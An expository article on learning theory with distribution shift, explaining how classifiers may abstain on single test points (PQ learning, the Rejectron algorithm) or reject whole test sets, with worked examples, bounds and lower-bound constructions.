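# Rejecting single test points or whole test sets when test inputs may come from any distribution

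## Why a learner must be allowed to refuse

In learning with distribution shift, a branch of learning theory, a classifier's training and test inputs come from different sources. The learning algorithm, or learner, receives labelled examples with inputs from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a second distribution Q, and must label inputs from Q. Standard theory assumes that P and Q are identical, and most earlier work on distribution shift assumed a limit on how much they differ. Since 2020, a number of papers have dropped all assumptions about Q and instead allowed the learner to refuse to answer, either on single inputs or on the whole test set.

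*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which began this line of work, gives the example of lung scans. A classifier that learned to spot abnormal scans from images taken before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because its training data contained none. Test inputs can also be changed deliberately. Spammers alter explicit images to get them past filters, sometimes just by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture, and the altered images may not resemble anything in the training set.

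### The setting and its vocabulary

In both examples, the rule that labels inputs stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Whether a scan shows an abnormality, for instance, does not depend on the year it was taken. Theorists call this covariate shift, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the simplest version of the problem. Covariate shift does not cover cases where the labelling rule changes, such as when a legislature redefines what counts as an illegal image between training and use.

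The learner is given a function class C that contains the labelling function f, but not f itself. A simple example is the class of thresholds on the real line. Each threshold function labels every number below some cut-off t positive and every number from t upwards negative. Halfspaces extend this idea to higher dimensions by labelling points according to which side of a hyperplane they lie on. In the plane, the hyperplane is a straight line.

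The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold labels the left of two points negative and the right positive. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3.

When P and Q are the same, a class of finite VC dimension needs only a moderate number of examples. The learner can use empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the function in the class with the fewest errors on the labelled sample. For thresholds, ERM places the cut-off somewhere between the largest positive example and the smallest negative one. The learner can err only in this gap, which shrinks as the sample grows. This is an example of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the classifier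 errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from P. For a class of VC dimension d, n examples bring ε down to roughly d/n. This bound does not cover running time, and ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*).

So far the labels have been noise-free, meaning that one function in C gives every training and test label. Labels are noisy if no function in C fits them all, for instance because radiologists mislabel some scans. The usual benchmark is then the joint optimal error λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single function in C can reach. It is zero when labels are noise-free. If the threshold with the smallest sum errs on 2% of training inputs and 3% of test inputs, λ is 0.05.

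The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If P is uniform on [−1, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1], the event "the input is at least 0" has probability 1/2 under P and 1 under Q. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is 1/2. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the distributions do not overlap.

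The PAC guarantee above is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every P. A distribution-specific guarantee holds for one fixed P, such as the standard Gaussian. Researchers accept that restriction mainly to obtain efficient algorithms. In the work on refusal, Q is arbitrary under both kinds of guarantee.

### Why no learner can answer everywhere

Suppose P puts all its mass on a single point. However many training examples the learner gets, it sees the label of that point alone, so it can only guess if it must label other inputs.

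Thresholds give a less extreme case. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let every training label be positive. The true cut-off could be any number from 1 upwards. Let Q be uniform on [1, 2]. With a cut-off at 1, every test input is negative, and with a cut-off at 2, almost every test input is positive. Both functions produce the same training samples and the same unlabelled test samples, so the learner cannot tell them apart, even with more data of either kind.

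The argument works for any two functions f₁ and f₂ in C that agree wherever P has mass. On each input where they disagree, a classifier h gives the wrong answer for one of them. Therefore

(error of h under Q if f₁ is true) + (error of h under Q if f₂ is true) ≥ Q(f₁ ≠ f₂),

and the larger of the two errors is at least half of the right-hand side. In the threshold example that half is 1/2, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

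The difficulty remains even when P and Q overlap. Let P again be uniform on [0, 1], with the true cut-off at 1/2. After n examples the learner has an excellent threshold, but it still cannot determine the labels in a small gap around 1/2. Inputs from P rarely fall in this gap, but Q may put all its mass there. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly point out that an adversary who finds a single input on which the classifier errs can repeat it until it makes up nearly all of the test set.

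Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned arguments of this kind into theorems. Domain adaptation is the older name for predicting under Q from labelled examples of P and unlabelled examples of Q, without an option to refuse. The paper examines three assumptions that researchers had relied on: covariate shift, a small λ, and a small distance between P and Q as measured through the class C. Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled training distribution and a test distribution such that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling function respects covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, yet the learner's test error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. A companion theorem gives the same result when the distance between P and Q, rather than λ, is held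 below ε. The theorems cover thresholds and halfspaces, among other classes.

The construction behind the companion theorem places points at equal small steps along the unit interval, with P uniform over the odd-numbered points and Q uniform over the even-numbered ones. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of P as of Q, so comparing them through thresholds shows almost no difference. All training labels are negative. One candidate labelling function makes every even-numbered point positive, and another makes them all negative. Since P and Q share no points, both candidates satisfy covariate shift, and whatever the learner outputs, its errors on Q under the two candidates add up to 1.

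One might hope to do better by reweighting the training examples until they resemble the sample from Q. Ben-David and colleagues show how that can backfire. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], with positive training labels everywhere except on the stretch from 1 − 3ε to 1 − ε, and let Q be uniform on the last stretch, from 1 − ε to 1. The best threshold for the whole training sample cuts at 1 − 3ε and so answers negative on all of Q. After reweighting, the learner answers positive there. If the test labels are positive, reweighting lowers the test error from 1 to nearly 0; if they are negative, it raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. The data in front of the learner are the same in both cases. (Negative test labels break covariate shift in this simple version, but interleaving the points of P and Q on the last stretch restores it.)

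These theorems do not cover noise-free labels from C, since in each construction at least one of the two candidate labelling functions lies outside the class. The odd-and-even construction, for example, is unavailable for thresholds under this restriction, because no threshold alternates between neighbouring points. The earlier example with Q on [1, 2] does use noise-free labels, and prediction still fails, but P and Q do not overlap there. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner proved that even with noise-free labels, very strong assumptions about how P and Q relate, and a small class that fits the test labels perfectly, the total number of examples needed can grow without bound as the domain grows. This makes learning on an infinite domain, such as the real line, little better than impossible.

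### What the classical bounds give instead

Domain adaptation theory answers with conditional guarantees. The standard bound, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, trace to earlier work by Ben-David, Blitzer and others, holds for every classifier h in the class:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + disc(P, Q) + λ.

Here disc(P, Q) is the discrepancy distance, which is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in C, between the probability that the two functions disagree under P and the probability that they disagree under Q. Mansour and colleagues showed that unlabelled samples of moderate size suffice to estimate it. They do not suffice to estimate λ, because λ depends on test labels that the learner never receives.

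The discrepancy is hard to compute because its definition ranges over every pair of functions in the class. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) report in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that the general problem is computationally hard.

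The bound can also be far too loose. For thresholds with P uniform on [−1, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 1], the classifiers with cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree with probability 1/2 under P and 1 under Q. The discrepancy is therefore 1/2, and the bound allows a test error above one half. But no event is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so a classifier with 1% error under P has at most 2% error under Q. And when the discrepancy is large because test error really can be high, as with Q on [1, 2], the bound doesn't give the learner a way to avoid that error.

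### Two places to put the refusal

In the threshold example, a learner that is allowed to refuse can answer positive on [0, 1] and abstain on [1, 2], and it makes no errors whatever the true cut-off is. Classifiers that abstain date back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but nearly all of the earlier theory assumed that training and test inputs have the same distribution. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) describe two frameworks that get around the impossibility of handling arbitrary shift. In PQ learning the learner abstains on parts of the test distribution, and in TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift) it may abstain on all of it.

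Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate refusing single points with intervals on the line, where inputs inside an unknown interval are positive and all others are negative. If the training sample contains positive examples, the learner can be certain of every label between the outermost positives and every label beyond the nearest negative on each side. This leaves one uncertain stretch on each side, and a learner that refuses points in both makes no test errors.

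The problem is harder when all training examples are negative, because the true interval may then lie in any gap between neighbouring training points, and refusing every gap would mean refusing everything. The learner therefore refuses only the gaps that contain more than some number k of the unlabelled test inputs, and answers negative elsewhere. Since the true interval fits inside a single gap, at most k test inputs receive a wrong label. This also handles an adversary who repeats one mistake many times, because the learner refuses any gap with more than k copies, even if each copy looks ordinary on its own.

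Refusing the whole test set is coarser than refusing single points. In the 2024 framework of Klivans and colleagues, the learner runs a test on its samples from P and Q. If the samples pass, it outputs a classifier that answers on every input and is guaranteed to have low error under Q. Otherwise, it rejects the test set and gives no answers.

A hospital may have trained its scan classifier before a new lung disease appeared and now need to label a month of new scans. A learner that can refuse single points would label the familiar scans and pass the unfamiliar ones to a radiologist. A learner that can refuse only whole test sets would either label all the month's scans and guarantee their overall accuracy, or send them all back.

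Real data suggest that the choice between rejecting single points and rejecting whole test sets matters. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took before and after COVID-19 emerged, together with a classifier for 14 pathologies. A statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the classifier's average score across the pathologies hardly changed. Rejecting the whole test set at the first sign of shift would have discarded answers that were, on average, about as good as before. However, an average can hide failures on a small group of unusual scans, and in simulated shifts, scores for individual pathologies were more likely to change than the averages. Detection also depended on sample size.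 When the share of male patients rose in simulation, samples of 500 images never produced a clear signal, and samples of 4,000 did so only once the increase reached 40%.

A learner that refuses everything never errs, so both kinds of refusal need a limit. Both frameworks define that limit in terms of the training distribution P. A PQ learner may refuse only a small fraction of inputs from P, and a TDS learner must accept the test set with high probability when the test distribution Q equals P. A fixed cap on refusals under Q would not work, because if P is concentrated on a single point and Q lies elsewhere, the learner should refuse almost all test inputs.

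## Rejecting single points: what PQ learning guarantees

A PQ learner outputs a classifier h together with a selector, which marks the set S of inputs on which h answers. On all other inputs the learner abstains. Goldwasser and colleagues, who introduced the framework, judge this output by two probabilities:

rej_P = the probability that an input from P lies outside S (the rejection rate)

err_Q = the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly (the selective error)

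The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. The labels are noise-free. The learner PQ-learns the class C if, for all distributions P and Q and every labelling function f in C,

rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the two samples. The definition also requires a polynomial running time and a sample size polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Q may depend on P, on f and on the learning algorithm, but not on the particular training sample.

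Later papers set a separate limit on each probability. When labels are noise-free, Chandrasekaran and colleagues require a selective error of at most ε and a rejection rate of at most η. A hospital could then require very few errors and accept more rejections.

The selective error is the share of wrong answers among all test inputs, including the rejected ones. A learner that answers 2% of test inputs and gets half of them wrong has a selective error of only 1%. Research on abstaining classifiers more often uses selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the usual aim as a trade-off between selective risk and coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers.

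The definition does not bound errors under P, but the learner can control them by mixing fresh unlabelled inputs from P with the inputs from Q in equal parts and treating the mixture as its test sample. Its selective error on the mixture is the average of its selective errors under P and Q. A PQ learner run with ε/2 in place of ε therefore keeps rej_P + err_P + err_Q at or below ε. It answers correctly on at least a 1 − ε fraction of inputs from P, as an ordinary PAC learner would, and still has a low selective error under Q.

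### Why the limit on rejections refers to P

A fixed limit on rejections under Q is impossible, but a limit under P still restricts them if the two distributions are close. "The learner rejects the input" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance. It follows that

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + (total variation distance between P and Q).

If P and Q are equal, so are the two rejection rates. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance between them is 1 and the bound is trivial.

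Between these extremes the bound can be very loose, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a sharper one for the region where the distributions overlap. Fix a number Λ and consider only the rejected inputs with Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x), which are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P. The sum of Q(x) over these inputs is at most Λ times the sum of P(x), so

probability under Q that the learner rejects x and Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) ≤ Λ · rej_P.

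In the earlier example, P is uniform on [−1, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1], so their total variation distance is 1/2. If the learner rejects 1% of P, the first bound allows it to reject up to 51% of Q. But no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so the second bound allows at most 2%.

Another example from Goldwasser and colleagues concerns edible mushrooms. The training distribution P is spread evenly over 100 species, and the test distribution is spread evenly over ten, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, mainly because each of the nine familiar species is ten times as common in the test data as in training. Yet a learner that never rejects inputs from P must answer on every familiar species, so it can reject only the new one, which makes up 10% of the test inputs. A learner that rejects 1% of inputs from P can also reject one of the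 nine familiar species, which makes up another 10%.

Given full knowledge of P and Q, a learner could easily build a good selector by rejecting exactly the inputs that are more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. Each rejected input then has P(x) < ε·Q(x), so the rejection rate under P is below ε. Each accepted input has Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε, so the selective error is at most 1/ε times the error of h under P. If h has error ε² under P, the rejection rate and selective error add up to at most 2ε.

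However, a learner cannot determine this selector from samples alone. On a large domain X, even telling whether P and Q are identical or disjoint takes on the order of √|X| examples, because in smaller samples hardly any input appears twice in either case. A PQ learner therefore cannot rely on estimating P and Q and has to use properties of the class C.

### The interval example in numbers

Intervals on the line show how knowing the class helps. If the training sample contains positive examples, the two uncertain stretches that the learner rejects are small under P. On each side of each end of the true interval, the nearest training point is about 1/n of P's mass away on average. The two stretches together hold about 4/n of P's mass, so with a thousand examples the learner rejects about 0.4% of inputs from P. If Q puts all its mass in these stretches, the learner rejects every test input.

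A developer may have to build a filter for illegal images without any illegal images to train on, so the case with only negative training examples matters in practice. In this case, the learner rejects all test points in any gap that holds more than k of the n test points, and it errs on at most k points.

It remains to count the rejections. Fewer than n/k gaps can hold more than k test points each. If P is continuous, then with probability about 1 − 1/n no gap holds more than 2 ln(n)/n of its mass. The rejection rate under P is then at most

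(n/k) · 2 ln(n)/n = 2 ln(n)/k.

A larger k lowers this bound but allows more errors. With n = 10,000 and k = 430, the learner errs on at most 4.3% of the test points and rejects at most 4.3% of P. Halving both percentages requires slightly more than four times as many examples of each kind. When the sample contains positives, doubling n is enough to halve the rejection rate.

### Why the learner needs the test points

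In the all-negative case, the learner uses the test points to decide which gaps to reject. If it had to fix S from the training sample alone, it would have no defence against an adversary who fills the test set with copies of one point that it accepts and misclassifies. Only the number of copies is suspicious, and the learner must see the test points before choosing S to take that number into account. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the same thing can happen without an adversary, when scans of a new disease look normal individually but form an unusual cluster.

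A learner that fixes S in advance is therefore safe only if it is never wrong on an accepted input. Rivest and Sloan (1988) require this in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner outputs a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and they call the learner reliable if the program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution.

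Their algorithm keeps a list of all formulas that fit the examples and answers only when they all agree. To keep the list short, a teacher splits a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches them one at a time. They illustrate this with the tax-law definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on age, income and family relationship. A program taught this definition in parts may answer "I don't know" about a great-great-great-granddaughter, but it will not misclassify her.

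Because such a program makes no errors on any input, its selective error is zero under every Q. It meets the accuracy and rejection limits of PQ learning without seeing any test points. But never erring is too strong a demand for many simple classes. Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, proved that rectangles require exponentially many examples even when training and test inputs both come from a uniform distribution. In the interval example, when the training sample has no positives, a learner that may never err has to reject every gap, and so nearly all of P. A PQ learner may make a few errors, so it can answer in every gap that holds few test points.

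Chow's reject option from 1957 handles inputs that are ambiguous even to a system that knows the exact probability of each label, such as a smudged letter that may be a "c" or an "e". Chow's rule rejects the letter if the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting. With noise-free labels, a system with full knowledge would never need to reject. A PQ learner, by contrast, rejects inputs because its training data do not determine their labels.

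### An adversary who sees the classifier

In the PQ definition, the test distribution Q cannot depend on the trained classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who tests images against the filter until one gets through. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second guarantee, against a "white-box" adversary who can look inside the classifier.

The learner first trains h on n labelled examples from P. Another n honest test points are then drawn from P. The adversary knows the training sample, the honest test points, f, h and the learner's code, and may replace any number of the test points with arbitrary inputs. Finally, the learner receives the altered test set without labels and chooses S.

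This version has no distribution Q, so the guarantee is stated in fractions of points. It bounds the sum of two fractions: the fraction of the altered test set that the learner answers wrongly, and the fraction of the honest test points that lie outside S. The second fraction includes honest points that the adversary has removed.

A false rejection occurs when the learner rejects a test point that the adversary left unchanged. Every such point is an honest test point outside S, so the guarantee also limits false rejections. Suppose a spammer replaces 300 of 1,000 uploaded images, and the two shares in the guarantee add up to at most 2%. Then there are at most 20 errors and false rejections combined. The learner may also reject all 300 replacements, for a total of up to 320 rejections. In this version, the share of points that the adversary replaces takes the place of the total variation distance.

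One reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a real attacker would also know S and pick points inside it that the classifier gets wrong. The limits on errors and false rejections still hold if the adversary can compute in advance which S a test set will produce, as it can when the learner is deterministic. They do not hold for a second test set that the adversary builds after seeing S, so against such an attacker the learner has to choose a new S for every batch.

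### Large and unequal rejections

A PQ learner may reject nearly all of Q and still satisfy the definition. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, acknowledges that the algorithm he developed with Goldwasser and two others might abstain on all test examples. The same problem arises in sequential decisions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert, such as a driver, and may stop partway through a run. They show that it stops in the test environment at most as often as in training, plus a total variation distance. They acknowledge that a large shift can make it stop in nearly every run.

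Many of these rejections are unavoidable because the labels are uncertain, but the definition also permits needless ones. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], let f be the threshold with cut-off 1/2, and let Q be uniform on [2, 3]. Once the training sample contains a negative example, every threshold that fits the sample is negative on all of [2, 3], so a learner could label every test input correctly. Yet a learner that rejects all of [2, 3] also satisfies the definition, because it rejects nothing under P and makes no errors under Q.

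Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, would predict a label in this case, because it rejects only points on which classifiers that fit the training data disagree. With any such algorithm, users can measure how much of Q it rejects using only unlabelled test inputs, but they would need labels to measure its errors.

High rejection rates are more troubling when they fall on one group of people. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the faces in the training data and 30% of the faces in the test data. A learner that rejects every member of the group, and nobody else, has a rejection rate of 2% under P, the same as a learner that rejects 2% of all faces at random. The definition does not distinguish between the two, although with the first one the entire group is denied service.

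Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning for some problems, such as classifying gender from photographs. Commercial systems for this task were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers had trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. Abstaining can protect an under-represented group from wrong labels, but it can also withhold correct ones, and it lets designers avoid collecting representative data.

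The reviewer who raised the white-box objection also doubted that natural shifts often call for PQ learning. A developer who knows the training data are unrepresentative and can collect test inputs could usually label some of them, and the reviewer considered it unethical to skip this step to save money. But labelling is not always possible. Goldwasser and colleagues mention an online platform that trains a classifier on public messages but must apply it to private ones, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to read and label.

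## Rejectron: rejecting points on which plausible classifiers disagree

When all training examples are negative, the interval learner described above rejects a gap between training points only if many test points fall into it. Rejectron extends this idea to every class of finite VC dimension, and Goldwasser and colleagues used it to prove that PQ learning is possible. The algorithm trains a classifier h, then looks for other functions in the class that fit the training data equally well but label many test points differently. It rejects any input on which at least one of these functions disagrees with h.

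Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a learner that rejected every test point with an uncertain label might reject the whole test set, even when P and Q are equal. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) Rejectron avoids this by ignoring disagreements that affect only a few test points.

### The algorithm

Rejectron receives n labelled examples from P, n unlabelled test points from Q and an error parameter ε. It uses ERM to train h on the labelled examples. Because the labels are noise-free, h makes no training errors. The set S of accepted inputs at first contains every possible input. Rejectron then repeats these steps:

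1. Among all functions c in the class C, find the one with the highest score, where score(c) = (share of test points that lie in S and on which c and h differ) − Λ · (share of training points on which c and h differ).
2. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and output h and S.
3. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 1.

The weight Λ is n + 1, so each training point on which a function disagrees with h lowers its score by (n + 1)/n. This is more than the function could gain by disagreeing with h on every test point, so any function that differs from h on the training sample has a negative score. Since h scores 0, the search always returns a function that agrees with h on all the training points.

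Rejectron keeps h and the functions c₁, …, c_T from its T rounds, so it does not have to store S as a set. Given a new input, it answers if all T + 1 functions agree and abstains otherwise.

Finding the function with the highest score takes a single ERM call on an artificial sample. This sample contains each training point Λ times with the label that h gives it, and each accepted test point once with the opposite of h's label. A function c makes Λ errors for every training point on which it differs from h, and one error for every accepted test point on which it agrees with h. Therefore

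errors of c = (number of accepted test points) − n · score(c),

and the function with the fewest errors has the highest score.

With n = 10,000, the artificial sample has about 100 million entries, nearly all of them copies. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, consider this impractical and use weights instead. Each training point has weight 1 and each of the m test points has weight 1/(m + 1), so all the test points together weigh less than one training point. They also extend the method to more than two labels. Because h's label then has no single opposite, they include each test point once with every label other than h's and divide its weight equally among these copies.

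The reduction assumes an exact ERM routine, despite the NP-hardness mentioned earlier. Klivans and colleagues note that Rejectron needs this routine even when P is a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose each classifier in C labels points inside some interval on the line positive and all other points negative. The ten training points are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all labeled negative, and h labels every point negative (its interval is empty). The ten test points are 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 4.5, 6.1, 6.5, 6.8, 8.5 and 9.3. Let ε be 0.2. With n = 10, Λ is 11.

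An interval differs from h exactly on the points it contains. Three candidates in the first round compare as follows:

| Candidate | Test points inside | Training points inside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 2.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6.1 to 6.8 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2.2 to 6.8 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 − 11 · 0.4 = −3.6 |

The long interval contains the most test points, but it also contains the training points 3, 4, 5 and 6, which h labels negative. The highest score is 0.4, which is more than ε, so Rejectron removes the interval between 2.2 and 2.7 from S. In the artificial sample of 120 entries, this interval makes six errors, one for each test point it leaves out. ERM could also return a slightly longer interval between 2 and 3 with the same score.

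Six test points remain in S for the second round. The interval from 6.1 to 6.8 now has the highest score, 0.3, and Rejectron removes it too. The remaining test points, 4.5, 8.5 and 9.3, lie in three different gaps, so an interval without training points can contain only one of them. The highest score is now 0.1, and the algorithm stops.

Rejectron has rejected seven of the ten test points and labels the other three negative. The true interval contains no training points, so it covers at most one of those three, and Rejectron misclassifies at most one test point. If P is uniform between 0.5 and 10.5, the two rejected stretches contain 12% of its probability mass.

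### Why errors and rejections stay low

The learner does not know the true labelling function f, but f belongs to C, so every search includes it. Since f and h both fit the training labels, they agree on every training point, and the score of f is the share of test points that are accepted and wrongly labelled by h. If this share were greater than ε, the highest score would be too, and the loop would continue. When the loop stops, at most a fraction ε of the test points are therefore accepted and wrongly labelled. This holds with certainty for any test set.

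The loop stops after fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than εn of the n test points from S.

It remains to show that Rejectron rejects little of P. It never rejects a training point, since every c it finds agrees with h on the whole training sample. But S might include all the training points by luck and still miss much of P. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out by counting how many different sets S the algorithm can produce.

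Imagine drawing 2n points from P and splitting them at random into a training half and a fresh half. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about VC dimension, a class of dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2n)^d ways. The T + 1 functions that determine S can therefore produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns of accepted and rejected points. If a pattern rejects r of the 2n points, the probability that all r land in the fresh half is at most 2^(−r). The probability that any pattern rejects r or more fresh points and no training points is then at most

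(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−r).

This becomes small once r is slightly larger than d(T + 1) · log₂(2n). Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, Rejectron rejects at most about a d/(εn) fraction of the fresh points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The argument fails if the class is too flexible for the size of the sample. A large neural network may be able to fit all the training labels and still disagree with h on almost any set of test points. Rejectron would then reject nearly everything, even when P = Q. Ginsberg and colleagues consider the algorithm's lack of any control on overfitting the most serious obstacle to using it in practice.

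### The rate, and why no learner can beat it

A smaller ε means fewer errors but allows more rounds, and so more rejections. The bounds ε on errors and d/(εn) on rejections are equal when ε is √(d/n). In full, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective error under Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate under P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

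The factor of 2 in the error bound covers the step from the test sample to the distribution Q.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, d = 10 and n = 10,000 give √(d/n) ≈ 3.2%. Without shift, an ordinary learner would achieve d/n = 0.1%. The difference grows as the target shrinks, and reaching 1% takes about 100,000 examples with arbitrary shift and 1,000 without.

The actual guarantee is much weaker at this sample size. With constants and logarithms included and δ = 5%, ε* is about 29%, and the limit on selective error is 57%, which is worse than random guessing. Reducing ε* to 3.2% takes about 1.2 million examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required sample grows than for choosing a sample size.

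Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no PQ learner can improve on the rate √(d/n) for every class. In their construction, C contains the functions that are positive on exactly d whole numbers and negative on all others. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, P is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 80,000, and Q is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 894. The ten positive numbers are chosen at random from those 894.

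Few training examples fall among the first 894 numbers, and on average about 789 of these numbers never appear in the training sample. The learner has three options for each unseen number:

- Rejecting it adds 1/80,000 to the rejection rate under P.
- Answering negative is wrong with probability about 10/894. The number makes up 1/894 of Q, so this adds about 10/894², or 1/80,000, to the expected selective error.
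- Answering positive is almost always wrong and adds about 1/894.

The range of Q is √(8dn) in general, which makes the first two losses equal. Any learner's rejection rate and selective error add up to at least about 789/80,000 on average, or 1%. For other values of d and n, this minimum is proportional to √(d/n).

If the test inputs came from P, answering negative on every unseen number would give an error rate of at most 10/80,000, or 0.0125%. The loss is larger under Q because Q gives each of the first 894 numbers about 90 times as much weight as P does. More unlabelled test points would not help, since the learner may already know Q exactly.

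Kalai and Kanade avoid this lower bound by changing the objective. They no longer limit rejections under P. Instead, each abstention on a test point costs a fixed amount α, and each wrong answer costs 1. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so that the total cost is as low as possible in the worst case over all functions that fit the training data. It finds these worst cases with the same kind of relabelled ERM call as Rejectron. Its expected cost per test point is at most

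α · (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

When P = Q, the first term is zero and the bound reduces to the usual rate d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the second term is about 3%, including all constants. In the whole-number example, the distance between P and Q is about 0.99, so the bound allows the learner to reject nearly every test point and incur a loss of α for each.

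This guarantee bounds only the average loss over draws of the samples. Kalai and Kanade show that a bound that holds with high probability needs an extra term of order α/√n, because the number of test points not covered by P varies from sample to sample.

### When an adversary picks the test points

Rejectron also works against the white-box adversary, who sees h and then replaces any number of the n honest test points. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the honest test points, the following holds for every altered test set at once. Rejectron answers at most a fraction ε* of the altered test set wrongly, and it rejects at most a fraction ε* of the honest points, where now

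ε* = √(2d · log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is about 17%.

The proof needs almost no changes. The limit on errors already holds for any test set. The adversary can influence which functions c₁, …, c_T the searches return, but the counting argument covers every combination of them.

The adversarial guarantee also lets a user choose any balance between errors and rejections. With 10,000 examples and d = 10, for instance, it allows 1% errors with 10% rejections, or 10% errors with 1% rejections, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee for future inputs from Q requires ε to be at least about √(d/n), because below that level a low error rate on the test sample does not ensure a low error rate under Q.

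A large training set cannot make up for a small test set against this adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to √(d/m) when there are fewer test points (m) than training examples (n). Correctly labeled training examples added by the adversary do no harm, because they only rule out more of the functions that could be f. However, Λ must then be larger than the new number of training examples.

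### Why a detector of test inputs is not enough

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points in which a simpler method fails. That method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever the classifier identifies as a test input.

Let C be the class of halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin, and let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Suppose P is uniform on u and −u, and Q is uniform on u, −u, v and −v. The learner can't infer the labels of v and −v from those of u and −u, so it should reject v and −v and accept the other two. But a line through the origin separates v from −v unless it passes through both, in which case it separates u from −u. So no halfspace in C contains both v and −v without also containing u or −u.

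Rejectron succeeds here because it compares two halfspaces. Suppose h is positive where x₁ + x₂ > 0, and c is positive where x₁ − x₂ > 0. Both label u positive and −u negative, but they disagree on two opposite wedges, one around v and the other around −v. No single halfspace has this shape. Kalai and Kanade instead split the inputs by h's label and then train a detector on each part. On the part that h labels positive, a halfspace can separate v from u.

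A detector can also reject too much. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q on [2, 3], the detector can separate the two perfectly and reject every test point, even when the training labels determine all the test labels. On easier problems a detector may still be good enough, as it was in Goldwasser and colleagues' letter-recognition experiments.

### URejectron: choosing what to reject without labels

URejectron, an unsupervised variant by Goldwasser and colleagues, uses only unlabelled training and test inputs to decide what to reject. In each round it searches for two functions c and c′ in C that agree on all training inputs and disagree on as many accepted test points as possible. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and stops when no such pair disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test points.

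For any training labels, f and any classifier h from C that fits those labels form such a pair. When the loop stops, f and h disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test points that URejectron has accepted, so h makes few errors there. The guarantee against an adversary has the same ε* as Rejectron's. Because URejectron ignores the labels, users can train the classifier separately and apply the method to problems with more than two classes.

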